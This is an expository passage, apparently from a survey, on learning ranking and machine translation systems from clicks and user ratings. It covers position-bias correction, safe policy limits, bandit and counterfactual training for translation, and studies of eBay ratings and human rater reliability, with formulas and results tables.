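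Differences between the training and test data are a more convincing explanation. Only 13% of the judged queries appeared in the training data. The models also learned from clicks on the top ten results, while the experts judged documents from the top 1,000 candidates, many of them presumably much less relevant. This difference in documents might also explain BM25's success. If nearly everything in Baidu's top ten already matches the words of the query, a model trained on those clicks would learn little about how much matching matters.

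The experts and the users may also have wanted different things. Someone searching Baidu may be several queries into a task, which an expert who sees only one query cannot know. Baidu's ranking may also have been so good already that there was little left to learn from its clicks. Hager and colleagues noticed that the methods with the best ranking scores tended to agree with Baidu's own order.

Another possibility is that position is only part of the bias, and some newer methods address this. *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025) lets the chance that someone looks at a result depend on the user, and *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (2025) uses Baidu's clicks to estimate propensities for whole queries. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) estimates distributions for relevance and bias instead of single values.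 *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* proposes making the ranking scores independent of the sources of bias. *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?* (2025) considers replacing clicks with relevance labels from a language model.

### Confounding by the old ranker

In 2023 Yunan Zhang and colleagues reported that two-tower models perform worse when trained on clicks from a better ranker. They blamed confounding. A good ranker puts relevant results at the top, so position and relevance are correlated in the log, and a model may attribute the effect of one to the other.

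In *Unidentified and Confounded?*, Hager and colleagues argue that this correlation is harmless by itself, because a two-tower model accounts for both position and relevance. Training adjusts the model until its prediction errors average zero for each document and for each rank. These averages give more weight to document-rank pairs that the old ranker showed more often. If the model can predict every click rate exactly, all the errors are zero and the weights make no difference. Otherwise, the old ranker's choices affect which errors cancel out, and therefore the estimates.

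Suppose an unrecorded business rule puts official websites first, and users prefer those sites. A model without data on which sites are official may attribute their extra clicks to the top position. It will then overestimate position bias and underrate the results at the top.

Hager and colleagues tested this with a million simulated searches. In one test, the old ranker used 136 document features, but the model had only 100 of them. In another, users' preferences followed a curve, but the model could fit only a straight line. In both tests, the estimates of position bias were wrong, and the error grew as the old ranker's ordering became less random. The error was just as large when the old ranker put the worst results first, so it came from the uneven placement of documents rather than the quality of the ranking.

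They also found a flaw in the earlier simulations, which had sorted documents by the experts' labels. No model could fully predict those labels from the available features, so the simulated ranker always had information that the features lacked. When a trained ranker replaced the labels, most of the decline disappeared.

The remedy, another kind of inverse weighting, divides each example's weight by the probability that the old ranker would put that document at that rank. In the simulations, this removed the old ranker's influence but not the error from the model's own limitations, and it had no effect when the ranking never varied. Hidden information of this kind may have played a part at Baidu, but Hager and colleagues did not test the remedy on Baidu's clicks.

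### Limiting how far a new ranking can move

An engineer who can't be sure of the correction can still limit the damage from a bad ranking. Swaminathan and Joachims had penalised uncertain policies, but their penalty depends on the probabilities of whole outputs, which are too small to use for rankings. In 2023 Gupta and colleagues based a penalty on exposure instead, meaning each document's share of users' looks. Their method picks the ranking with the highest value of

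Û − √( (Z/N) × ((1 − δ)/δ) × D ).

Here Û is the IPS estimate of how many relevant results a user will look at per search, Z is the sum of the probabilities of looking at each rank, and N is the number of searches. D measures how much the new shares of exposure differ from the old ones. It is the sum over all documents of the new share squared divided by the old share, so it is 1 if nothing changes. If the click model is right, the true value is at least the value of this expression with probability 1 − δ.

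For documents A and B, Z is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The old order gives A two-thirds of the exposure and B one-third. Swapping them raises D from 1 to 1.5 and Û from 0.7 to 0.8. With δ = 0.05 and 1,000 searches, the penalty grows by 0.04, less than the 0.1 gain in Û, so the method makes the swap. With 100 searches and the same click rates, the penalty grows by 0.12, so the method keeps the old order.

*Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that this guarantee fails if users do not behave as the click model assumes. More data then makes the problem worse, because the penalty shrinks while the error remains. Gupta and colleagues extended the penalty to trust bias and doubly robust estimation in 2024, but the extended version has the same weakness.

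Their alternative, proximal ranking policy optimisation (PRPO), does without a click model for its guarantee. It adapts proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning method that is also common in language model training, by removing the reward for moving a document too far from its old place. If ω₀ is the weight that the ranking score gave a document in its old position and ω is its weight in the new one, the document contributes

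- r × min(ω/ω₀, ε₊) if its estimated value r is positive,
- r × max(ω/ω₀, ε₋) if r is negative.

On a common ranking score, moving a document from rank 8 to rank 1 multiplies its weight by 3.2. With ε₊ = 1.15, a document with a positive value that starts at rank 8 gets full credit by rank 5, and moving it higher adds no credit. Gupta and colleagues proved that, for any loss an engineer will accept, some choice of limits keeps the new ranking within that loss, however users behave. The same limits also cap how much the ranking can improve.

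They tested the methods on three search data sets with simulated clicks. When the simulated users behaved as assumed, both PRPO and the extended penalty matched the old ranker within about 500 searches and avoided the early failures of plain doubly robust learning. The researchers then reversed the click probabilities, so that users preferred irrelevant results. With fixed limits, PRPO lost at most about 10%, 12% and 20% of the old ranker's score on the three data sets, while the ranker trained with the penalty got much worse as clicks accumulated.

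An engineer who wants to keep improving the ranking has to loosen the limits over time. In their main experiments, Gupta and colleagues let a document's weight change by a factor of up to N/100, where N is the number of searches, so the limit was 2 after 200 searches and 100 after 10,000. By then the limits offer little protection, and the new ranking is again only as safe as the click model is accurate.

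## Translation from simulated ratings and unexplored logs, 2015–2021

A translation service shows one translation per sentence, so it cannot rely, as a search engine can, on differences in how far users read down a list of results. It must either vary its output on purpose or learn from a log without exploration. Researchers, many of them at Heidelberg University, tried both, at first using automatic scores instead of users' ratings.

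### Sample, score, update

Sokolov and colleagues presented their method in 2015 and named it bandit structured prediction. "Structured" means that the output has many parts that depend on each other, like the words of a sentence. The method repeats four steps:

1. The system receives a source sentence x.
2. It draws a translation y at random from its own probabilities π(y | x).
3. It receives one score for that translation.
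4. It adjusts its weights to make the translation more or less likely, depending on the score.

The random draw provides exploration. The system will often try alternatives when it is less certain, but it will nearly always show a translation it strongly favours.

The goal is to raise the expected reward J = Σ_y π(y | x) R(y), where R(y) is the score that translation y would get. The sum covers every possible translation, far too many to score. A short piece of calculus avoids the problem. Let ∇ stand for the gradient, which lists how fast a quantity rises as each weight of the system rises. Since ∇π = π ∇log π,

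∇J = Σ_y R(y) ∇π(y | x) = Σ_y π(y | x) R(y) ∇log π(y | x).

The last expression is an average over translations drawn from π, so the system can draw one translation, multiply its reward by ∇log π(y | x), and get an unbiased estimate of the gradient. This gradient is called the policy gradient, and the training rule based on it is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. The rule needs no propensities because the system learns only from translations it has just drawn.

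A single update can still move the probabilities in the wrong direction. Suppose the thunderstorm sentence has only two translations. The system draws "heavy" 70% of the time and "violent" 30% of the time, and their rewards are 0.4 and 0.8. Each translation's probability is proportional to the exponential of its adjustable strength, as in the Bradley-Terry model. If R is the reward for the translation drawn, drawing "violent" changes its strength by R × (1 − 0.3), and drawing "heavy" changes the strength of "violent" by −R × 0.3. The table leaves out the step size, which multiplies every change equally.

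| Translation drawn | Probability | Reward | Change to "violent" | Change to "violent" with a baseline of 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Heavy" | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.12 | +0.036 |
| "Violent" | 0.3 | 0.8 | +0.56 | +0.196 |
| Average | | 0.52 | +0.084 | +0.084 |

Any positive reward makes the translation the system drew more likely, so seven updates in ten make the better translation less likely. This can be fixed by subtracting a baseline from every reward, ideally a number close to the average reward. Drawing "heavy" then earns a negative reward, so the update makes "violent" more likely whichever word the system draws. The baseline doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and so Σ_y π ∇log π = ∇ Σ_y π = 0. But it reduces the standard deviation of the updates from 0.31 to 0.07.

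Sokolov and colleagues minimized a loss of 1 − BLEU (on the scale from 0 to 1), which is equivalent to using BLEU as the reward with a baseline of 1. A perfect translation causes no change, and any other translation the system draws is made less likely, with a larger step the lower its BLEU. Their system gave each translation a list of features φ(x, y), so ∇log π(y | x) was the features of the drawn translation minus the average features under the current policy.

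The method was tested on a French-to-English system trained on European Parliament debates, which it had to adapt to news commentary. For each sentence, the learner reordered a list of 5,000 candidate translations. BLEU rose from 25.8 to 27.1, while a system tuned on news references reached 28.5, so learning from scores alone closed nearly half the gap. The adapted dueling bandits method reached 27.3. But the learner could go through 43,194 sentences up to 100 times and receive a new score each time, and real users would not provide four million ratings for a gain of 1.3 points.

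### Scores or preferences

The following year, Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues looked for an objective that needed less feedback. In *Learning Structured Predictors from Bandit Feedback for Interactive NLP*, they compared the expected loss, which the 2015 method minimises, with two alternatives.

The first alternative learns from pairwise preferences. The system draws one translation from its usual probabilities and a second from a reversed copy of itself, which favours whatever the system considers bad. The probability of drawing the pair y_i and y_j is proportional to

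exp(w · (φ(x, y_i) − φ(x, y_j))),

where w is the list of weights. If y_j turns out to be better, the loss is 1 and the system makes that pair less likely. Otherwise the loss is 0 and nothing changes. The system learns only from its surprises, and a judge never has to put a number on quality.

The second alternative, cross-entropy, divides each drawn translation's score by its current probability. Standard theory predicted that learning would be fastest with this objective because it is convex, meaning it has no false optimum where a learner can get stuck. Like IPS, though, it gives improbable translations enormous weights, so the researchers had to set a minimum value for the probabilities.

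The table gives the results for two versions of the French-to-English system. One reordered a fixed list of candidates, and the other searched for a new translation after every update and used many more features.

| | Starting system | Expected loss | Pairwise preference | Cross-entropy | Tuned on references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering: BLEU | 25.9 | 26.9 | 27.5 | 27.6 | 28.4 |
| Reordering: rounds of feedback | – | 3.8 million | 1.2 million | 1.2 million | – |
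| New search: BLEU | 26.5 | 26.7 | 27.3 | 27.1 | 28.3 |
| New search: rounds of feedback | – | 370,000 | 115,000 | 281,000 | – |

Pairwise learning needed about a third as many rounds as expected loss, and it also needed the fewest on three other tasks. Sokolov and colleagues attribute its speed to smaller random variation in the updates, which outweighed the theoretical advantage of cross-entropy. The judge has to read two translations in each pairwise round, so the saving in effort is smaller than the saving in rounds. Faster learning did not always produce a better system. In handwriting recognition, pairwise learning stopped with 33% of letters wrong, compared with 26% for the other two methods and 10% for ordinary supervised training.

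### From features to neural networks

By 2017 neural networks had replaced feature-based systems in much translation research. A neural system writes one word at a time, choosing each from a probability distribution over its vocabulary, so it is easy to sample a random translation. That year, Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler applied the same methods to a neural system in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*. They again trained the system on parliamentary debates, then adapted it to news commentary and TED talks. The reward was a variant of BLEU that works better on single sentences.

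Their best results used the running average of past rewards as the baseline and built rare words from fragments.

| | News commentary | TED talks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 27.20 | 24.35 |
| Expected loss, no baseline | 30.09 | 28.54 |
| Expected loss, average-reward baseline | 31.28 | 30.24 |
| Further training on reference translations | 33.31 | 36.23 |

The gains of 4.08 and 5.89 BLEU points were several times those of the feature-based systems. The baseline contributed 1.2 and 1.7 points of these gains, respectively. Learning from scores also preserved more of the system's earlier performance. Adapting to TED talks this way lowered its score on parliamentary debates from 31.8 to 29.8, whereas training on TED references lowered it to 23.4.

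Pairwise preferences did poorly here, adding at most 1.79 points on news and 0.26 on TED talks, though training stopped after far fewer rounds. The way the system generated pairs may partly explain this. Reversing a neural system's ranking of words at every position produces gibberish, so Kreutzer and colleagues reversed it at one random position and drew the other words normally. The judge then often compared a translation with a slightly damaged one, which may teach the system little beyond avoiding that kind of damage. The result is therefore weak evidence against pairwise preferences as a form of feedback.

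### A critic that predicts the score

An average-reward baseline treats all sentences alike, although a score of 0.4 may be excellent for a difficult sentence and poor for an easy one. Nguyen and colleagues used a baseline that depends on the sentence and on the words written so far. Their method, advantage actor-critic, trains two networks. The actor translates, and the critic predicts the final score of an unfinished translation. For a translation of m words, the actor's update is

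Σ_t (R(y) − V(y_<t, x)) ∇log π(y_t | y_<t, x), summed over t = 1 to m,

where y_t is word t, y_<t stands for the words before it, and V is the critic's prediction. The critic learns by reducing the squared difference between its predictions and the scores that arrive.

Suppose the critic predicts a score of 0.3 before the first word and 0.6 just before the last, and the finished translation scores 0.5. The first word gets credit of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so it becomes more likely in this context. The last word gets 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 and becomes less likely. A single score for the whole sentence can therefore reward some words and penalise others, though the credit is only as accurate as the critic's predictions.

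The researchers first tried a critic that predicted a separate value for every possible next word, but they could not get reasonable results. It tended to overestimate the value of words the system rarely tried, the same weakness that led the advertising reward model of Strehl and colleagues to implausible choices. A critic that predicts only the average outcome is less prone to this error because rare words hardly affect an average.

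### Simulating careless raters

Earlier experiments had given the learner the exact score on which the researchers would later judge it. Nguyen and colleagues distorted the scores first, to imitate three flaws of human raters. If s is the true score, between 0 and 1, the learner saw one of the following:

- **Coarse scales:** the score rounded to one of g + 1 levels, round(g × s) / g. With g = 5, a score of 0.43 becomes 0.4, and with g = 1 it becomes 0.
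- **Variance:** a random draw from a bell curve centred on s. A factor λ multiplies the curve's variance, and λ = 1 matches the disagreement among real raters.
- **Skew:** the score raised to a power, s^ρ. A harsh rater with ρ = 4 turns 0.5 into 0.06, while an encouraging one with ρ = 0.5 turns it into 0.71.

The researchers fitted only the variance to human ratings, using the 7,200 sentences that crowd workers had scored. Raters disagreed most about middling translations, so the researchers modeled the standard deviation with two straight lines. On a scale of 0 to 100, when the average score was below 50, the standard deviation was about 0.64 times that average. Above 50, it was about 0.67 times the distance to 100. The standard deviation is therefore about 19 points for a translation averaging 30, 33 for one averaging 50, and 7 for one averaging 90. The researchers tried a range of settings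 for the scales and the skew.

The tests used TED talks in German and Chinese, translated into English. With exact scores, one pass over about 165,000 sentences raised the average sentence score by 2.8 points for German and 1.1 for Chinese. BLEU on new sentences rose by 1.8 and 0.9. Training on the references for the same sentences raised BLEU by 1.5 and 1.2, so training on scores worked slightly better for German and slightly worse for Chinese. However, the system had already seen over 95% of these sentences with their references, so it had little more to learn from the references.

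| Flaw | Effect on the gain in average sentence score |
|---|---|
| Six or more levels | None |
| Two levels | Smaller, but still at least one point |
| One fifth of human variance | None |
| Full human variance | About 30% smaller |
| Most degrees of skew | At most 10% smaller |
| Extreme harshness (ρ = 4) | Up to 35% smaller |

Noise did the most damage, but more data can help. Averaging five independent ratings of each translation would reduce the variance to the harmless level, though it would require five times as many ratings. The simulated noise depended only on the true score, but Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that real raters may disagree more about some kinds of sentences than others.

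The robustness to skew is less reassuring. Harshness was simulated by raising every score to the same power, so it never changed which of two translations scored higher. None of the simulated raters preferred longer translations or familiar wording, for example. The experiment therefore shows that a learner can cope with noisy raters and consistently harsh ones, but it does not test what happens when raters favour the wrong translations.

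### A public competition

In 2017, Amazon and Heidelberg University ran a shared task that opened the problem to other teams. Each team trained a German-to-English system mostly on news and political text, then adapted it to Amazon product descriptions. The server sent about 1.3 million German descriptions, one at a time. According to the task announcement (WMT, 2017), feedback would be based on several quality measures, but the server used only sentence-level BLEU.

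The references made the task harder than adapting to new vocabulary. Editors had written them to suit Amazon's customers, expanding abbreviations, correcting typing errors and rewording descriptions. About half the pairs had originally been translated from English to German, and the organisers reversed them. The reference for a German phrase meaning "for strong, shiny nails" was therefore the clumsy English original, "great for strengthen your nails and enhance shine". An accurate translation could get a low score for reasons the learner could not detect.

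Sokolov and colleagues reported each system's total score over the full sequence. The table leaves out some of the weaker entries.

| System | Learned from the scores? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the German text | No | 64,482 |
| News translation winner of 2016 | No | 139,668 |
| Neural, expected loss with average-reward baseline | Yes | 212,703 |
| Neural, unchanged throughout | No | 222,066 |
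| Feature-based, best learner | Yes | 225,535 |
| Feature-based, unchanged throughout | No | 229,622 |
| Neural, expected loss without baseline | Yes | 237,663 |
| University of Maryland, selected training data | No | 248,333 |
| Neural, trained on the hidden references | – | 780,580 |

The best learner beat its unchanged counterpart by 7%. The Maryland team did better without using the scores. After seeing the German product descriptions, they picked the most similar sentences from the existing training data and trained on those again. For adapting to a new subject, the source sentences were at least as useful as 1.3 million scores, though a team could use both. The large gap between the learners and the system trained on reference translations also shows how little information the scores contained.

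Total reward is a strict test of learning because it includes the reward lost to exploration and early mistakes. The organisers also measured how far each system's running average fell short of the reference-trained system's. By that measure, most learning happened in the first 100,000 sentences, and some learners ended close to the Maryland system despite a weaker start.

The average-reward baseline had added more than a point of BLEU on both news and TED talks, but here it did worse than no baseline. The proof that a baseline leaves the average update unchanged does not cover how quickly a particular system learns with particular settings. The organisers did not explain the reversal.

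### Logs with only one translation

Both the competition and the earlier experiments let the learner choose what to show. Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, studied the more realistic case of a company that always shows its single best translation and trains on the log later. They tried this even though the impossibility result of Langford and colleagues suggests that it cannot work in general.

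If the old system always showed the same translation, every propensity is 1, so IPS corrects nothing. What remains is the deterministic propensity matching objective,

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ r_t × π(y_t | x_t),

where y_t is the logged translation of sentence x_t, r_t is its reward and n is the number of log entries. The new system scores well if it gives high probability to logged translations with high rewards. Unfortunately, it scores even better if it also gives high probability to the bad ones.

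Suppose the log has two sentences, each with one translation, and the translations received rewards of 0.9 and 0.1. The table compares the sum of reward times probability with a normalised version, which divides that sum by the total probability of the logged translations.

| Probability of the good translation | Probability of the bad translation | Plain sum | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
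| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.9 |

The plain sum is highest when the system gives both translations a probability of 1, so training teaches it to repeat everything in the log, even the worst translations. Swaminathan and Joachims had described this problem as propensity overfitting, and normalisation is their remedy with all propensities set to 1. With normalisation, repeating the bad translation lowers the result from 0.9 to 0.5, so the system learns to avoid it.

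The last row shows a remaining problem with the normalised value, which is still 0.9 when the good translation has a probability of only 1%, because only the proportions between logged translations matter. Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation*, proved that the objective reaches its maximum whenever at least one translation with the highest reward keeps some probability and every translation with a lower reward has none. If the log had a third sentence whose translation earned 0.8, the learner would maximise the objective by reducing that translation's probability to zero too. Nothing in the objective prevents the removed probability from going to translations worse than the logged ones.

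One precaution is to stop training early, when results on separate test sentences begin to fall. A better cure is to add a reward model q, which predicts the reward of any translation, logged or not. The "doubly controlled" objective is

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ [ (r_t − c q(x_t, y_t)) π̄_t + c Σ_y q(x_t, y) π(y | x_t) ],

where π̄_t is the probability of the logged translation divided by the average of all such probabilities in the log. This adapts the doubly robust estimator, with the second part covering everything the new system might produce. The constant c sets how much to rely on the reward model, and the researchers calculated the value that minimises random variation.

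In the example, suppose the reward model predicts 0.4 for one alternative to the bad translation and 0.05 for another. The second part of the objective is now higher if the probability taken from the bad translation goes to the first alternative, even though neither alternative appears in the log.

Lawrence and colleagues tested this on feature-based systems, one translating German TED talks and the other French news, both into English. They also created logs from systems that drew their translations at random, to measure how much the lack of exploration hurt the results. The table gives the gain in BLEU on test sentences.

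| | TED talks | News |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised only | +0.67 | +0.94 |
| With reward model, c = 1 | +1.41 | +1.05 |
| With reward model, calculated c | +2.02 | +1.13 |
| With reward model, calculated c, log with exploration | +2.09 | – |
| Tuned on references | +2.82 | +2.81 |

On TED talks, the best method closed over two-thirds of the gap to a system tuned on reference translations, and exploration improved results very little. On news, results were also similar with and without exploration. Lawrence and colleagues concluded that deterministic logging is acceptable in practice.

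Their explanation is that the variety of sentences provides exploration by itself. The system may never use "violent" in the thunderstorm sentence, but it uses the word in other sentences, and those translations get good or bad scores. This is consistent with the impossibility result, which applies when feedback on one kind of input provides no information about another. Learning to translate this way relies on the opposite assumption, that a word or phrase that works in one sentence will tend to work in similar ones. The method works only as well as that assumption holds, and it gives no guarantee for words that the old system never used.

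The reward model used ten decision trees to predict a translation's BLEU score from its features. Its average prediction was within one point of the true average, but its predictions for single sentences were typically off by 15 points on TED talks and 11 on news. It was still accurate enough to help make better translations more probable.

Evaluating a new system from the log was harder than training one. The researchers set aside 10,000 sentences with random translations and used them to estimate the BLEU of the system tuned on references. On TED talks, the estimates were 4 to 8 points too high. On news, they ranged from 7.8 points too low to 6.6 too high, and the best was off by about 1 point. Training improved BLEU by at most about 2 points, so an engineer relying on these estimates could easily have rejected a better system or accepted a worse one.

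Normalisation was also hard to apply to neural systems, because every update requires the current probabilities of all the logged translations. With a large network and a long log, that takes too much memory. Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler left this problem open in 2017.

### Was the reward doing the work?

In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) questioned whether the gains from reinforcement learning had much to do with the reward. They suspected that training mostly made the system's likely words even likelier, and that this alone could raise BLEU.

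A translation system that samples its own outputs mostly samples words it already considers likely. If rewards are positive and there is no baseline, each sample makes the chosen word more likely, so likely words tend to become more likely whether or not they are right. Averaged over all possible samples, a constant reward should have no effect on the weights, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline has none. But that average includes rare samples of unlikely words, which cause large changes in the opposite direction. In real training, the system samples only a few words in each context and may miss these rare cases. In a simulation where every word earned a reward of 1, a single update was far more likely to raise the combined probability of the ten most likely words than to lower it.

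In another simulation, the reward was 2 for the correct word, 1 for each of the ten words that were most likely at the start, and 0 for all others. The starting probabilities came from a real translation system with a vocabulary of 30,715 word fragments. Even with updates about a thousand times larger than usual, the correct word became the most likely within 100,000 steps only if it had started in second place. If it started below fourth place, its probability had hardly changed after a million steps. In the real system, the correct word was fourth or lower in about half the cases where it was not first, so reinforcement learning would be very unlikely to fix those errors.

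Choshen and colleagues then trained a full German-to-English system with BLEU as the reward. BLEU rose only from 30.31 to 30.73, while the entropy of the system's word choices fell from 3.45 to 2.82, meaning that it spread probability less evenly across words. According to a later summary by their critics, the most damaging result was that a constant reward raised BLEU by a similar amount. If that held generally, users' ratings could hardly change what a translation system had already learned.

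In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) argued that the earlier analysis had neglected baselines and ways of increasing exploration, and had tested only systems already trained on the kind of text being translated. They used rewards to train two German-to-English systems on TED talks, one previously trained on the same talks and the other only on a general collection that included news.

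| Training | BLEU, system that knew the talks | BLEU, system new to the talks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward, average-reward baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| BLEU reward, five translations per sentence | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Reference translations | – | 29.38 |

For the system new to the talks, the constant reward sharpened the probabilities more than any other method, but it made translations worse with the usual settings and added only about 0.1 points with smaller updates. The real reward added 2.3 points, or 4.2 with a baseline, so sharpening cannot explain these gains. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also found that a baseline and more random draws helped move correct words up from low ranks, which Choshen and colleagues had feared was close to impossible.

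No method added more than about half a point for the system already trained on the talks, close to the 0.42 points Choshen and colleagues had found. In both studies, reinforcement learning did little for a system that had already learned what the reward could teach it. A constant reward produced that small gain in one experiment but not in the other, and neither study settles why. The later results answer the broader criticism more convincingly, since the purpose of user feedback is to teach a system something new.

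Minimum risk training produces the largest gains. It scores several translations of the same sentence and shifts probability towards the better ones. Choshen and colleagues proved that its usual form does not maximise the expected reward, though it works well in practice. The method suits an automatic score better than a human reader, who would have to rate five translations of every sentence. All these methods also need a reasonably good starting system, because one that produces random words would almost never receive a reward to learn from.

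Other researchers also had mixed results. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, found training unstable, but with careful choices they set a new record on a Chinese-to-English test. A survey, *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), concluded that reinforcement learning seldom improved on the strongest systems of the time. It also reports that when Google used the technique, BLEU scores improved but human evaluations did not. A system can learn to score higher on BLEU without producing better translations for its readers, which is a different problem from the one Choshen and colleagues raised.

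## Real users and recruited raters judge translations, 2018–2021

Until 2018, researchers who trained translation systems on user ratings mostly simulated them with automatic scores. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) used real ratings from eBay's logs in the first attempt to improve a neural translation system with feedback from ordinary users.

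### Star ratings on eBay

eBay translates product titles for shoppers who speak other languages. A Spanish-speaking shopper who moved the mouse over a translated title saw the English original and five stars for rating the translation. eBay gave no instructions on what the stars meant. The log held about 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles, and 58% of the titles had an average of five stars.

Kreutzer and colleagues asked three bilingual experts to rate a balanced sample of 1,000 translations. The experts' average ratings had effectively no correlation with the users' (−0.05). A title for three varieties of bean seed, for example, got one star from users and an average of 4.66 from the experts. The researchers could not tell whether users had been rating the translation, the photograph, the product or the whole purchase, and some users may have given false ratings on purpose.

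The experts' ratings were not a reliable standard either. Their agreement with each other, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.12, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa is a harsh measure for star ratings because it treats 4 versus 5 as the same amount of disagreement as 1 versus 5. Even so, a value this low suggests that product titles, which are often strings of keywords, are hard to rate.

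Experts agreed with each other more when asked an easier question. Three other experts looked at 2,000 of the users' ratings and said only whether they agreed with each one. Their kappa was 0.45, and the majority agreed with 42.3% of the ratings. They tended to accept the high ratings and reject the low ones. This is a problem for a system that learns from the ratings, because when most of the logged ratings are fives, the low ones should provide most of the information.

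### Real stars, shuffled stars and no stars

Kreutzer and colleagues wanted to improve a system trained on 2.7 million sentence pairs, which included parliamentary debates and film subtitles but no product titles. They first applied the methods that Lawrence and colleagues had developed in 2017 for logs without exploration. They then tried the much simpler method of training the system to imitate the logged translations as if they were human references.

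| Training | Use of the stars | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 28.38 |
| Logged translations weighted by rating | Real ratings | 28.19 |
| The same | Shuffled ratings | 28.19 |
| The same, with a reward model | Real ratings | 28.41 |
| Imitating five-star translations | To select translations | 34.35 |
| Imitating a random selection of the same size | None | 34.16 |
| Imitating all logged translations | None | 34.47 |

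Shuffling the star ratings gives each translation a rating that belongs to another. This destroys any information in the ratings but leaves the rest of the training unchanged. BLEU was the same with real and shuffled ratings, so the system had learned nothing useful from the real ones.

The methods could learn from better feedback. When the researchers replaced the star ratings with simulated scores for product titles, weighting by score raised BLEU to 30.19, and adding a reward model raised it to 31.11. Shuffling the simulated scores lowered it to 28.20. But in a second simulation, with French news, weighting by score gained nothing and the version with a reward model gained only 0.65 points, so neither method was dependable even with clean scores.

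Training the translation system against the reward model raised the predicted rating without improving the translations, an early example of a problem that matters for RLHF. The reward model's predictions had a correlation of only 0.12 with users' ratings of other titles, compared with 0.88 when it learned from simulated scores. Training raised the predicted rating from 53.9 to 55.4, but BLEU hardly moved, and the translation edit rate (TER), the amount of editing needed to turn the output into the reference, worsened from 57.6 to 64.3. The predicted rating could rise in this way because the reward model greatly overestimated the quality of translations with serious errors.

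Imitating the five-star translations added six BLEU points, but the ratings do not appear to explain the gain. Imitating everything in the log, regardless of rating, worked slightly better (last row of the table). The amount of data does not explain this result, since a random selection came within 0.2 points of the five-star selection, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The logged translations came from eBay's production system, which had experience with product titles. A system that had never seen a product title could therefore learn a lot by copying these translations, regardless of how users rated them. The methods that weighted each translation by its rating did not gain this benefit, probably because they changed the system in much smaller steps and pushed it away from translations with below-average ratings. Any experiment that trains on a better system's output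 needs the same control, a system that copies the output and ignores the ratings, because otherwise the benefit of copying looks like a benefit of feedback.

### Words from the search box

The same study also used an implicit signal. When a shopper searches eBay in Spanish, the site translates the query into English, finds matching products and translates their titles into Spanish. If the shopper clicks a title, the log records the query, the title and its translation. Shoppers presumably know the usual word for what they want to buy, so the query is a clue to how the title should be translated.

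One shopper typed "candado bicicleta", meaning "bicycle lock". The translated product title contained "bicicleta" but used "cerradura" for "lock", which more often means a door lock. Query recall, the share of the query's words that appear in the translated title, was therefore 0.5.

Kreutzer and colleagues removed examples where the query was the same in both languages or the English title contained almost none of the translated query. That left 164,065 examples, 15% of the original collection. They then rewarded the system for each word that matched a word in the query, allowing for small differences in spelling. With this reward alone, the system would have learned to produce only query words, so they also trained it to imitate the logged translations.

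| | BLEU | Query recall |
|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 28.38 | 45.96 |
| Production system's logged translations | – | 65.33 |
| Imitating all logged translations | 34.39 | 63.21 |
| Imitation plus reward for query words | 34.52 | 68.12 |

Query recall rose by 22 points, 17 of them from imitation alone. The query words added the other 5, enough for the new system to overtake the one it was copying. However, the reward measured recall, so some increase was expected. BLEU is a more independent check, and the query words raised it by only 0.13 points beyond imitation, although TER also improved by a point.

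In one title, the system learned a better word for makeup brushes but translated the cosmetic "foundation" as "fundación", the word for a charitable foundation.

This signal also avoids part of the problem with clicks in search. The click only determines which titles enter the log, while the reward comes from the query. If shoppers click too readily on the top results, the log will contain too many of those titles, but their translations will not score higher.

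### How consistently people rate and compare

The eBay ratings might have failed because shoppers were careless, because product titles are hard to judge, or because star ratings are a poor way to collect feedback. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) studied the method of collecting feedback under more controlled conditions. They recruited university students fluent in German and English to judge translations of TED talks.

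The researchers used 400 pairs of translations, each with one from a general system and one from a system adapted to the talks. They chose pairs of similar length that differed most in quality according to an automatic score. Sixteen students rated the 800 translations one at a time on a five-point scale. Fourteen students saw them in pairs and chose the better one or said they had no preference. A quarter of the material appeared twice, to test whether each student would give the same answer again.

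Kreutzer and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance).

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, like kappa. It can also treat a 4 and a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5, which Fleiss's kappa can't.

| Judgments | Agreement between raters | Average agreement with oneself |
|---|---|---|
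| Five-point ratings | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Normalised | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Normalised, 8 most consistent raters | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Normalised, most disputed translations removed | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Pairwise choices | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| 5 most consistent raters | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Most disputed pairs removed | 0.35 | 0.57 |

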